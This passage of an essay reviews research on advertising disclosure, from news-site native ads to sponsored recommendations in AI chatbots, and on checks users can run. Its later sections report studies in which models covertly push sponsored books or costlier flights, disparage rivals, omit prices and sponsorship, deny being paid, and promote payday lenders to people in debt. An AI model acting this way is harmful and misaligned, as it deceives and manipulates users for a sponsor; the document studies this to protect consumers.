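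The finding on position has had less follow-up than the one on wording. Amazeen and Wojdynski did not vary position, so their national experiment cannot confirm it. FTC staff, in a study described below, moved labels directly above an ad or to its left, and recognition improved. That result is compatible with the case for the middle, because many of those ads were short listings among search results. Someone who looks at a two-line listing will probably see a label that touches it, whereas a label above a 500-word article is out of sight by the second paragraph.

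### Prominence and the sponsor's logo

Amazeen and Wojdynski tested two visual styles for labels, one with small, light grey text on a white page and the other with larger, heavier text on a red rectangle with a shadow. The share of readers who recognised the advertising was 5.5% with the first style and 11.0% with the second. Doubling the rate is a good result for a change of font and colour, but almost nine in ten readers who were shown the second style still didn't recognise the advertising.

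Half of the labels also carried Bank of America's logo, and recognition was 10.5% with the logo and 6.6% without it. The evidence for this effect was weak in the basic analysis but stronger when the analysis controlled for readers' age, education and other characteristics.

A logo has a drawback that the other changes lack. In earlier work, Wojdynski found that a logo made readers more likely to recognise the article as an ad, but also more likely to mistake the label itself for a display ad. A reader who makes that mistake has noticed the label and knows that a bank is advertising on the page, but thinks that the label is the ad and the article under it is news.

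### Repetition

None of these experiments compared showing a label once with showing the same label several times. The nearest evidence is in *Saving Media or Trading on Trust?* (Amazeen and Muddiman, 2017), in which some readers saw a notice before the article as well as a label on it. The article was a real native ad about Ben & Jerry's turning ice cream into energy. The notice explained that someone other than the publisher had funded the content, and called this "sponsored content". Amazeen and Muddiman call the method inoculation, after the theory that forewarning helps people resist persuasion.

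Forewarned readers were more likely than others to say that the page carried advertising (40% versus 25%). Some of them described banners that did not exist, so part of this increase was general suspicion. Among readers who said they saw advertising, 27% of the forewarned group and 17% of the rest pointed to the label, but this difference was not statistically significant.

That last comparison covers only 82 people, and it probably understates the effect because forewarned readers were more likely to say yes in the first place. Multiplying the rates from the two stages (0.40 × 0.27 and 0.25 × 0.17) suggests that about 11% of all forewarned readers cited the label, compared with about 4% of the others. The gain is still small in absolute terms, and the warning did not change how persuasive people thought the article was meant to be or how likely they were to buy the company's products.

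### Changing everything at once

In December 2017, FTC staff published *Blurred Lines*, their report on a study the agency had commissioned in 2014 and 2015. The study covered paid search results as well as native ads. MediaPost's *FTC: 'Common Sense' Techniques Improve Ad Disclosures* describes two groups of 24 people. One group saw web pages much as they had originally appeared, and the other saw them with redesigned labels. Half of the eight pages were shown on a desktop computer and half on a phone. Four were search results from Google and Bing, and the other four came from Yahoo, *Time*, the *Chicago Tribune* and the men's magazine *Gear Patrol*.

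The redesign combined most of the choices above. DWT's *FTC Issues Staff Report on Consumer Recognition of Paid Advertising* (2018), a law firm's summary, lists clearer words, darker text on a lighter background, borders or shading around the ads, and labels where people were more likely to look. On Google's shopping results, for example, a bright yellow "Ads" icon replaced the word "sponsored". On *Time*'s mobile page, the researchers deleted the heading "Around the Web", centred the words "Paid Content" above the recommended links and added the word "Ad".

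Recognition of ads rose by 21 percentage points overall, with similar increases for search and native ads and on phones and desktops. Manatt's *FTC Tests How Blurred the Ad Lines Are* reports that the increase was between 10 and 45 points in 13 of the 17 ad conditions. The FTC concluded that "commonsense disclosure techniques" can greatly improve recognition.

The study cannot show which technique produced the effect, because each page changed in several ways at once. Covington & Burling's *FTC Studies Effectiveness of Disclosures in Contexts of Search Engines* (2018) notes that the combined effect was statistically significant but that the staff did not test individual changes. The researchers also had to judge whether a participant had recognised an ad, using interview answers, comments, and mouse and eye movements. The study had only 48 participants, so the 21-point difference suggests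 that ordinary design changes can matter a good deal, but it is not a forecast for other pages.

Even after the redesign, many people still missed some of the ads, especially native ads that closely resembled the articles around them or appeared in publications with a strong journalistic reputation. Others assumed that every search result promoting a business was an ad, including unpaid ones. This second error can make a label look more effective than it is. A student who assumes that every laptop recommendation is paid for will correctly identify the Norvane pitch as paid, but will also mistake the honest comparison for paid content. To measure whether a label helps people tell paid content from unpaid content, researchers have to test people on both.

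### Seeing a label and understanding it

A reader can fail to recognise an ad because she never saw the label or because she saw it and did not grasp what it meant. If the label is her only clue, then

share who recognise the ad = share who see the label × share of those who understand it.

If 40% of readers see a label and half of those understand it, 20% recognise the ad. Moving the label to a place where 90% see it raises recognition to 45%. Rewording the label without moving it can raise recognition to at most 40%, because the other 60% of readers still don't see it. Moving it and wording it so that everyone who sees it understands it raises recognition to 90%.

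The eye-tracking results allow a rough estimate of whether more readers missed the label or looked at it without recognising the ad. If equal numbers of readers saw each position, about 63% looked at the label (the average of 40, 90 and 60), but only 17% recognised the ad. So about 37% never looked, and another 46% looked but did not identify the article as advertising. Some of that 46% may have looked at the label without reading it, or understood it and then forgotten. Even so, on this estimate only about one in four of those who looked recognised the ad, so better placement alone would have left most readers unaware.

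The calculation also helps explain why recognition can stay low even after a real improvement. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, changing one feature at a time doubled or tripled a recognition rate that was very low to begin with.

### The Covert Advertising Recognition and Effects model

Some readers work out that an article is an ad without using the label. Wojdynski and Evans included this possibility in their Covert Advertising Recognition and Effects (CARE) model, published in 2020. It extends the persuasion knowledge model with an account of how people realise, or fail to realise, that someone is trying to persuade them.

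Amazeen (2021), in *Native Advertising in a Mobile Era*, models how a reader recognises a native ad. The model begins with the reader's situation, particularly her ability and motivation to process the page. A small screen on a crowded train reduces her ability, and boredom reduces her motivation. She may then recognise the ad by either of two routes. On the "top-down" route, she reads the label and interprets the article in light of it. On the "bottom-up" route, she notices features of the text or its surroundings, such as repeated mentions of a bank, and infers that the bank paid for the article.

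Either route activates what the model calls an advertising schema, the expectations she has built up from past advertisements. She now reads the article as an attempt to persuade her. Her response then depends on what she thinks of the information and of how openly the publisher presented it, so people may respond well to a useful, honestly labelled article even when they recognise it as an ad.

Readers can also recognise an ad from its text, which raises the total. If 20% of readers recognise it from the label, and 10% of the remaining 80% from the text, the total is 28%. *Effects of Disclosure, Placement Type and Ad-Context Congruence*, a later experiment, found evidence for both routes. A disclosure raised ad recognition directly. Naming the brand in the text raised it indirectly, by helping readers recognise the brand, and this effect varied with how well the ad fitted its surroundings.

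Amazeen tested the part of the model about the reader's situation. She randomly assigned 82 students to a phone or a desktop computer. She told some to read an article carefully because they would be asked about its author and source, and told the others to read only for as long as it interested them. Recognition was 5% on phones and 23% on desktops, or about 2 of 39 people and 10 of 43. With numbers this small, the difference was no longer clear once she controlled for other factors, and she treated it as not statistically significant.

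Motivation had a clearer effect in her analysis: recognition was 28% among the careful readers and 8% among the others. However, the second group appears to include students whose version had no label to recognise. Excluding them would raise that group's figure to about 15% and narrow the gap from 20 percentage points to about 13. Motivation was again associated with recognition in a larger online pilot with 565 people. Hardly any of them used a phone, so the pilot provides little evidence about the effect of screens.

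Some reader characteristics matter regardless of the situation. In the national sample, younger and more educated people were more likely to recognise the ad, as were people who follow the news mainly for information. This fits a model in which people draw on past experience with online media to recognise ads. It also means a label tested on university students will probably look more effective than it is for the public.

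### What happens after recognition

Recognising a native ad seems to make readers find the publisher less credible. Amazeen and Wojdynski's participants rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 on a seven-point scale if they had recognised the ad and 4.46 if they had not. Those who saw a clearly separate display ad instead rated it 4.39. Participants who recognised the native ad also had a lower opinion of advertising in general but, unexpectedly, a higher opinion of journalism. This may be because people who can spot imitation news have more regard for real news.

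These comparisons are weaker evidence than the ones about labels because the researchers could randomly assign labels but not recognition. There were only about 66 recognisers, and they were younger and better educated than the other participants, so they may already have had different opinions of publishers. Amazeen and Muddiman also found lower ratings among recognisers, with a larger drop for an invented news site than for established newspapers. The national experiment found no such difference between Vox and the newspapers.

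If the cost is real, publishers have a reason to prefer labels that satisfy a regulator but make little impression on readers. Amazeen reports in Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* that critics have accused Twitter and the *New York Times* of making their labels less prominent. But disguising ads has commercial drawbacks too. *Native Advertising in Online News* (Aribarg and Schwartz, 2020) used online and field experiments to compare native and display ads in the same position on a news page. Native ads drew more clicks, while display ads drew more visual attention, made the brand more recognisable and left people with more trust in the website. An advertiser that wants people to remember its name may therefore gain little from disguising its ads.

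Readers who recognised the article as an ad also argued with it more as they read, which is the resistance the persuasion knowledge model predicts. But people can recognise an ad and still act on it. Waikar (2018) describes a field experiment by Navdeep Sahni and Harikesh Nair with more than 200,000 users of a restaurant search app. Some users saw restaurant ads with no label, some with a typical small label, and some with a bold, highlighted one. Users responded to the typical label much as they did to the highlighted one, so Sahni and Nair concluded that those likely to respond could already spot the typical label. Even users who saw an ad and did not click on it were much more likely to call the restaurant than users who saw no ad.

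This is the best evidence against the gloomy findings from news sites, and it comes from real behaviour on a large scale. The two sets of results may both be right, since people searching for a restaurant are already shopping and probably expect some listings to be paid for, while people opening a newspaper article expect a reporter to have written it. It is hard to say which group chatbot users resemble, because the student asking about laptops is shopping but may believe she is consulting an adviser.

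### From an article to a conversation

The findings on wording should carry over best to AI assistants, because they concern what ordinary words mean to people. A label in a chat should say that somebody paid and name them. ChatGPT's "Sponsored" tells readers who know the word that somebody paid, but not who. Neither "Sponsored" nor a label naming a payer suits a shop that promotes its own stock, because nobody paid for the promotion.

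The percentages for top, middle and bottom labels should not be applied to chats because a chat, unlike a news page, grows and scrolls. A notice at the start of a conversation may be several screens away when the pitch appears. The underlying idea that people see a label placed where they are already reading is a reasonable guess for chats, but it needs to be tested on chatbots.

In these experiments, the whole article was the advertisement, so a label anywhere on the page applied to all of it. But an assistant's answer may contain one paid sentence among nine unpaid ones, and a reader who understands the label may still not know which sentence it refers to.

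The bottom-up route is probably also weaker in a chat. A bank's name stands out in a news article because reporters do not usually keep praising one bank. The student asked for a laptop, so she cannot tell from a laptop's name who paid. She is more motivated than someone skimming the news, which should help, but her attention is on the answer. Amazeen's careful readers knew they would have to answer questions about the source, but nobody gives the student that instruction.

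Finally, participants in these experiments typically saw just one native ad, one time. A student may use the same assistant every day for years. She could become much better at spotting its labels than these readers were, or stop noticing them.

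## Labelling paid recommendations inside a conversation

Researchers have since tested labels in chats, where an assistant can argue for a paid product as well as display it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. Most talked to a shopping assistant running on one of five leading models of early 2026 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2).

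Each time the assistant searched the catalogue, the software returned the five closest matches and marked one of them, at random, as sponsored, although no publisher had paid. Because the choice was random, the sponsored book was on average as good a match as the other four, and people who ignored sponsorship would take it about 20% of the time. The effect of promotion is the amount by which the actual rate exceeds 20%.

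There were five conditions:

- **Search placement.** Participants used an ordinary search page with ten books on it. The two sponsored ones came first, without a label.
- **Chat placement.** The assistant showed five books in a row that participants could swipe through. The sponsored one came first, and all five had their catalogue descriptions.
- **Persuasion.** The researchers told the model to push the sponsored book strongly and never to reveal that it was doing so.
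- **Labelled persuasion.** The model pushed just as hard, but the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products, and the word "Sponsored" appeared beside those books.
- **Hidden persuasion.** The model had to push the sponsored book without arousing suspicion, and to keep its descriptions of all five books to a similar length.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Accuracy of those who reported bias | Detection score |
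|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

### What people chose

Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference by itself. The share of participants who took a sponsored book was 22.4% with search and 26.8% with chat, a gap that could easily be chance. When the model argued for the sponsored book, the share rose to 61.2%. The sponsored book came first in both chat conditions, so the difference of 34.4 percentage points is the influence, in Qiu and Mei's sense, of the instruction to persuade. That instruction led about one in three participants to take a sponsored book when they would otherwise have taken another.

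The warning and label together brought the share down by 5.7 points, to 55.5%. The drop was not statistically significant, but this does not show that labels have no effect, because the 95% interval, adjusted for the number of comparisons, runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. Results also differed across the five models. With GPT-5.2, participants chose sponsored books more often in the labelled condition (60.0%) than in the unlabelled one (47.6%), while the average for the other four models fell by about 10 points. Each of these figures rests on only about 80 people, so the GPT-5.2 result may be chance, but the difference between models is another reason not to treat the label's effect as zero. Still, on the best estimate, about five-sixths of the effect of persuasion (28.7 of 34.4 points) remained despite the disclosure.

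Hiding the persuasion weakened it far more than labelling it did. When the model had to avoid suspicion, it pushed less hard, and only 40.7% of participants chose a sponsored book, though this was still well above the 26.8% for chat placement. On these figures, a shop would have sold more sponsored books by labelling open persuasion than by hiding it.

### Who noticed

After choosing, participants answered whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books that the assistant had seemed biased towards. A participant's detection score is the share of those books that really were sponsored, so someone who names two books and is right about one scores 50%. Anyone who reported no bias scores zero. The average for a condition is therefore roughly

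detection score = share who reported bias × average accuracy of those who did.

In the persuasion condition, 22.3% of people reported bias and 80.1% of those named the right books, which gives a score of about 17.9%. If everyone who reported bias had named the right books, the score would have risen only to 22.3%. If everyone had reported bias and been as accurate as the people who did, it would have been 80.1%. Most of those who failed therefore did so because they didn't notice any bias. People who did notice usually knew which book the model was promoting, whereas on the search page, those who reported bias did little better than guessing. The search page group seem to have been suspicious in general, like the newspaper readers who remembered banners that were not there.

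The score is a poor measure of whether people understood the label. The researchers asked about "bias" and did not mention sponsorship, so a participant who understood the word "Sponsored" but still thought the assistant gave fair advice would have scored zero. Salvi and colleagues write that nearly two in three people in the labelled condition failed to identify the promoted products, but most of those people never had the chance, because only participants who reported bias went on to name books. The researchers also did not ask whether anyone had seen the label. The 35.1% probably understates how many people knew that some books were sponsored, but it may be a fair estimate of how many thought this had affected the advice.

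### A book or a dollar

Participants could keep the book they had chosen or swap it for a $1 bonus. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and let everyone decide again.

| Condition | Kept the book before the explanation | Kept it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% |
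| Labelled persuasion | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Hidden persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% |

The differences in the middle column are small enough to be chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models produced genuine conviction, since participants whom a model had persuaded kept their books at least as often as the rest. But the choice between keeping a book and taking $1 is weak evidence of conviction. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet more than 60% of people in every condition preferred $1, so most of them cannot have wanted their book very much. The sponsored book was also picked at random from five good matches, so people who took it had no particular reason to regret it. The result does still count against the idea that the models pressured people into choices they disliked.

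Few participants changed their choice after learning the truth. In the persuasion condition, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, and 5 people switched from the dollar to the book. The share keeping the book showed a net drop of about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion conditions, including the labelled one, where participants had already been told that the chatbot would promote some products. The label may not have made this clear to them. But the explanation also presented the study as one about manipulation by AI, which might have put participants in any condition off their choice. Even in the chat placement condition, where the assistant had only put the sponsored book first, the share fell by 3.2 points. The remaining difference of about 2 points might reflect a reaction to the persuasion itself.

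### How the models made their case

Salvi and colleagues classified the models' descriptions of books by eleven strategies, six that promote a book and five that disparage it. Three AI models labelled the descriptions in all 1,207 persuasive conversations, and a strategy counted only when all three agreed. The resulting labels closely matched those of two human coders on a sample of descriptions.

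The table lists seven of the strategies, with examples from the laptop case. The last column uses data from the persuasion condition. It gives the share of sponsored books that got each treatment minus the share of other books that did.

| Strategy | What it might sound like | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong praise | "The Norvane is a joy to use." | +96 |
| Personalisation | "You carry your laptop all day, so this one is made for you." | +65 |
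| Praise that nobody can check | "Critics consider it a landmark." | +43 |
| Popularity as a reason to buy | "Thousands of students swear by it." | +33 |
| False praise | "It won laptop of the year." (It did not.) | +3 |
| Caveats | "The Calder is decent, though the battery may frustrate you." | −55 |
| Thin description | "The Calder is a 13-inch laptop." | −42 |

The other four strategies were presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality, comparing a book unfavourably with another on the list, reporting a bad reception that nobody could check, and making false claims against a book. Models in the labelled condition occasionally used the first, turning the disclosure into a selling point.

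The models also wrote more about the sponsored book, by about 67 words in the persuasion condition, 64 in the labelled one and 29 in the hidden one, but there was almost no difference in the chat placement condition. Because the sponsored book was chosen at random, this comparison is close to a large-scale counterfactual test. Models that had to hide their aim mainly stopped giving the other books thin descriptions. The gap for thin descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, while the gap for caveats fell only from 55 to 38.

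The language about sponsored books was more confident and slightly less analytical than the language about other books. The political chatbots, by contrast, persuaded best when they gave many facts. People may have less use for evidence when choosing a novel than when forming an opinion on a policy.

Salvi and colleagues then checked which strategies predicted that a participant would choose a sponsored book. They compared conversations in which a model treated all the books alike with ones in which it used a strategy entirely in the sponsored book's favour. Participants were 20.9 points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model put caveats on every rival and none on the sponsored book. The difference was 18.9 points for thin descriptions of rivals and 11.8 points for personalisation. Strong praise had no clear link to the choice.

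Part of the reason is statistical. The models praised the sponsored book in nearly every conversation, so praise could not predict much, even if it worked well. But criticising the alternatives may also help because someone picking one book from five is comparing them. A remark about the Calder's battery may rule it out, which praise for the Norvane would not do. A caveat can also seem candid, because people don't expect a salesman to volunteer a product's faults.

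These are only associations, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random but let the model choose its strategy. If a participant asks for a novel about the Second World War and the sponsored book happens to be the only one of the five that fits, caveats about the other four are justified, and the participant would probably have picked the sponsored book anyway. The estimates are also somewhat fragile. When Salvi and colleagues added measures of length and style to the analysis, the figures for caveats and thin descriptions fell to 14.2 and 17.0 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

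### Why the label did so little

Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw that a book was sponsored but did not take this into account when judging the advice. In their words, the label "did not make the model's argumentative behavior legible as persuasion".

The list of strategies supports this explanation better than the detection scores do. The label was beside the sponsored book, but the caveats and thin descriptions appeared under the other four, which had no label. In the laptop case, a student who sees "Sponsored" next to the Norvane might discount the praise for it. But the label gives her no reason to discount the complaint about the Calder's battery, even though that complaint serves the same sponsor. The models also used nearly the same mix of strategies with the label as without it.

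But the explanation also has to account for the warning. Participants in the labelled condition knew before they started that the chatbot would promote some products, which is close to an intent disclosure. They may have thought "promote" meant listing some books first, as on a shopping site, rather than arguing for them. The experiment cannot settle this because everyone in the condition got both the warning and the label.

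Alternatively, participants may have understood the arrangement and not minded. All five books matched their request and the book was free, so a sponsored one was as good a choice as any. Users of the restaurant app in Sahni and Nair's field experiment likewise acted on ads that they could apparently recognise. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to ask participants whether they saw the label and whether they thought the assistant had described the other books fairly.

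Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive, as one would expect if people mainly need to know that they are hearing an argument. But *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a flattering chatbot on 2,610 people, including a warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot without reducing its influence. Salvi and colleagues' explanation is therefore plausible, but even a label that describes a chatbot's behaviour may not reduce its influence.

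### How far the bookshop result carries

The comparison between labelled and unlabelled persuasion is weaker than it looks, because the two conditions belonged to separate studies. The unlabelled one ran from 19 to 26 January 2026 and the labelled one from 9 to 11 February, so participants were not randomly assigned between them. Both groups came from the same platform and went through the same screening, so a large difference between them seems unlikely. But the gap between the two conditions is only 5.7 points, and a modest difference between the groups could create or hide a gap of that size. The comparison between the labelled and hidden conditions is more reliable because those two ran together.

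The stakes were also low, since participants risked only a free book. The researchers had asked them not to look up the books elsewhere, whereas a student about to spend $900 can read reviews and probably would. Choosing a novel also rarely has a wrong answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a label protects people from a bad purchase.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg dealt with this last problem in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (2026) by offering a choice between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The effect was just as strong when the researchers presented the chatbot as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. This suggests that disclosure also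 has a weak effect on choices other than books, even when one option is clearly worse. However, people may be more careful with their savings than with virtual funds.

Each participant in the bookshop used the assistant once. Someone who shops with the same assistant every month might come to trust it more, or learn what "Sponsored" means there. The sponsored books were also picked at random. A real advertiser would pay to appear when its product suits the customer, which would probably make the persuasion stronger.

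### Asking the chatbot about its ads

A label may affect what people think of the assistant as well as what they choose. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), later published in a journal as *Ads That Talk Back*, studied this with 179 people and a chatbot that mentioned products in its answers. Participants believed they were assessing the chatbot's personality. In a session of about half an hour, including surveys, they used it for a few short tasks, such as writing a story, planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Meanwhile, the software built a profile of each person and used it to choose products. Some got no ads, some got unlabelled ads, and some got ads with a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the answer. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half the older GPT-3.5.

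Between 67% and 88% of people in the groups shown ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. Some assumed that the chatbot mentioned LinkedIn or Coursera because those companies are popular, and some mistook the advertisers' links for sources. With GPT-4o, participants rated the chatbot with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than the one without ads. The ads are unlikely to have improved the answers, and answers with ads scored worse in a separate automated test of the system. A user's satisfaction with an answer therefore doesn't show that it is free of advertising.

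Labelled ads made people trust the chatbot less and find it more intrusive, and some said they felt tricked. The judgment that such ads are manipulative came largely from the end of the survey, when the researchers raised the subject of advertising with everyone, including people who had seen no ads. Across all the groups, 26 participants named manipulation as a drawback. This finding therefore reflects what people think of the practice once someone describes it to them, much more than how they react to a small blue link. The differences in ratings are also rough, because there were only about 30 people for each combination of model and ads.

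About half of the participants who had the link noticed it, but almost nobody clicked it to see the explanation of the ad and the profile behind it. Tang and colleagues give the number who clicked as four in one place, three in another, and two in their slides. About 18 participants instead raised the ads with the chatbot, and many of them told it to leave the products out. One typed, "remove the portion about nike, please." GPT-4o usually complied, but GPT-3.5 struggled to.

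Users understandably try to change a chatbot's behaviour by talking to it, since that is how they do everything else there. Tang and colleagues propose building the controls into the conversation, so that users can ask why an ad appeared, which parts of an answer a sponsor influenced, or how to see fewer ads. But these controls work only if the chatbot's answers are true. One participant asked the chatbot whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and it said no. An operator offering such controls would have to give the model accurate information about its sponsors and test whether it passes this on to users.

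A label in the chat window doesn't cover text that people copy and send to somebody else. In one of the cover letters, the chatbot had the applicant, a teacher, describe using Canva, the advertised design tool, to make classroom materials. The "Sponsored" link stayed in the chat window, so a school that received the letter would have read a product placement in the teacher's own voice.

### Where a labelled ad should go

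In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested which ad position people prefer and whether labelling the ad changes that preference. They matched each of 258 conversations with one short ad and inserted it before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, leaving the answer itself unchanged. Students and researchers from several universities compared the four versions in pairs, once with the ads unlabelled and once with them marked "Sponsored". For each of the six possible pairs, they answered six questions, including how smoothly the answer read and which version they preferred overall. This produced 18,576 judgments (258 conversations × 6 pairs × 2 labelling conditions × 6 questions).

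Ai and colleagues used these to calculate a score for each position. The four scores add up to 1, so a position that people liked as much as the others would get 0.25.

| Overall preference | Before the answer | Early | Late | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled ad | 0.132 | 0.234 | 0.352 | 0.281 |
| Labelled ad | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.252 | 0.364 |

If ties and the order of presentation are left aside, the chance that people prefer position *a* to position *b* is

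*v*ₐ / (*v*ₐ + *v*ᵦ),

where *v* is a position's score. For an unlabelled ad, people would prefer the end to a late position 44% of the time (0.281 / 0.633). With a label, the figure is 59% (0.364 / 0.616). An unlabelled ad near the end of an answer can pass for part of it, but a label turns the same sentence into an interruption, and people would rather have the interruption once the answer is over. The label moved the judgments about trust in the same direction. The end's score for seeming trustworthy and not manipulative rose from 0.279 to 0.432.

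ChatGPT's standard ad is a labelled box below the answer, the position participants preferred. When asked which ad they would click if they had to click one, they also chose that position most often, with or without a label. This suggests that the operator can please both users and advertisers, although no actual clicks were observed.

Participants preferred labelled ads at the end of the answer, where they also found them hardest to notice. The end scored 0.091 for visibility, against 0.605 for the position before the answer. Participants compared two versions side by side and knew that each contained an ad, so their preferences do not show whether an ordinary user would notice the label. Designers who follow these preferences may choose a label that annoys few people partly because most don't see it.

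Operators who test such designs on AI models instead of people may get unreliable results. Ai and colleagues tried eight leading models as judges, and even the most consistent ones reversed about a quarter of their verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions. Nearly all the models favoured placing the ad at the end whether or not it had a label, so a test that relied on them would have missed the main finding.

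An ad's position matters only when the ad is a separate passage. In the bookshop, the persuasion was spread across the descriptions of all five books, so a designer could not have moved it to the end by moving a single sentence.

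## Checking an answer that carries no disclosure

A student who gets the Norvane pitch without a label can still test it. Some checks take a few seconds in her current chat, while others need a fresh chat, special software or several hundred answers. Every check misses some kinds of slant, and the quick ones work best on an assistant that isn't trying to hide anything.

### What models do when they know the sponsor

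*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how sponsored assistants behave by having 23 models play the assistant on a flight-booking site. The system prompt named a few airlines that paid the site a commission, and encouraged but did not require the model to favour them. The user asked for a flight, and the model chose between a sponsored one and another at roughly half the price. The researchers drew the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so a preference for a particular airline's name cannot explain the results.

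Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, Qwen 3 Next in 70%, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users whose messages suggested a well-paid job, compared with 49% for users who seemed poorer. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the spread between them probably matters more than any single figure.

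In another experiment, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about either flight, so a user who checked the facts would have found nothing wrong. When models raised the sponsored flight, they left out its price 21% of the time on average and the sponsorship 65% of the time. Even-handed wording is also poor evidence that no sponsor exists, because Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted, yet did not mention the sponsorship in about 98% of cases.

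### Checks inside the same chat

The easiest check is to reread the answer and compare how fully it treats each option. The student can look for the price, weight, battery life, storage and main drawback of each laptop. If the answer gives most of these for the Norvane but says only "cheaper models exist" about the rest, she knows what to ask next. A missing price deserves particular attention, given what Wu and colleagues found.

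An answer may say more about one laptop because it suits her better, so uneven treatment does not prove advocacy. An answer can also advocate for one laptop while treating them all about equally. In the bookshop experiment, models that had to hide their aim cut the extra wording for the sponsored book by more than half, and participants rarely caught them. Comparing how the answer treats each laptop also won't reveal one that it leaves out.

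She can instead ask for a table with the same facts about every option, which makes the assistant fill the gaps. *Just Ask for a Table* tested this kind of request. It repeated the flight experiment on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, the two OpenAI models from the original experiment that its researchers could still access. They ran 100 trials per model, then added one of four short requests to the user's message and ran the trials again. The table below shows the share of answers that recommended the sponsored flight.

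| Added to the user's message | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight and do not discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

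When asked for a table, eleven of the twelve models recommended the sponsored flight in at most 1% of trials. The exception, a small IBM model, recommended it in 8%. For GPT-4o, an operator instruction to serve only the customer was much less effective than the request for a table, reducing the rate from 45% to 26%.

The paper's title overstates the table's role, though. The request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and the sponsored flight was always more expensive, so any model that followed the instruction had to reject it. Telling models to pick the cheapest, with no table, worked nearly as well. The experiment cannot show how well a table works alone, or how well either request would work when the sponsored product is cheap and bad. For a choice like the student's, where price competes with weight and battery life, the more general lesson may be to state a criterion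 before asking for a recommendation. "I'm usually near a socket and want to spend as little as possible" leaves the assistant less room to decide what matters.

Asking a model to be independent worked least well. One of Google's small open-weight models, gemma-4-E4B, recommended the sponsored flight in 46% of trials with that request and 45% without it. Telling models to disregard the sponsor worked well on average, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still chose the sponsored flight 13% of the time. The researchers attribute this to training that ranks the operator's instructions above the user's. If so, telling models to disregard the sponsor may become less effective as developers strengthen that ranking, while asking for a table may stay effective longer because it does not contradict the operator's instructions.

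These checks help only people who know to ask and are already comparing options. In a separate test, the system prompt told models to promote payday lenders, and the user described being in financial trouble. The two OpenAI models mentioned such lenders or loans in all 200 answers, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts come from a keyword search, so they may include a few answers that warned against the loans. The researchers did not try their four requests in this test, but they doubt the requests would protect someone in distress, who is not able to compare options.

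The student can also ask for the strongest case against the recommendation. This could bring out the Calder's price and storage, which the pitch omitted. Neither Wu and colleagues nor *Just Ask for a Table* tested this request, so its value is a guess. A model can produce objections to anything, so she learns nothing just from getting some. She should look for a fact that would have changed her mind and that the first answer had no good reason to leave out. An assistant that favours the Norvane may also offer objections that are easy to dismiss, such as a limited range of colours.

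The user could also ask whether anyone has paid for the recommendation or told the assistant to prefer a product. A "yes" with details is worth following up, although models sometimes make things up about themselves. A "no" is much weaker evidence, because the system prompt may tell the model to keep the arrangement secret. One of Tang and colleagues' participants got a "no" from a chatbot that was carrying ads at the time. The model may also have no information about the arrangement. As Camargo points out, a company that adjusts the scores behind a model's choice of words adds nothing to the text the model reads, so the model could truthfully report that it had no such instructions. Wu and colleagues' figure of 65% is about models that stayed silent when nobody asked, so it does not show how many would lie in reply to a direct question.

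### Starting again elsewhere

The student can run a rough version of the counterfactual test in a fresh chat by pasting in both specifications with the names swapped, so that the Calder now has the 14-hour battery and the higher price. If the assistant still recommends the Norvane, and now explains that storage matters most, the name is probably part of the reason. She should give the same details about herself each time and turn off any memory of past chats.

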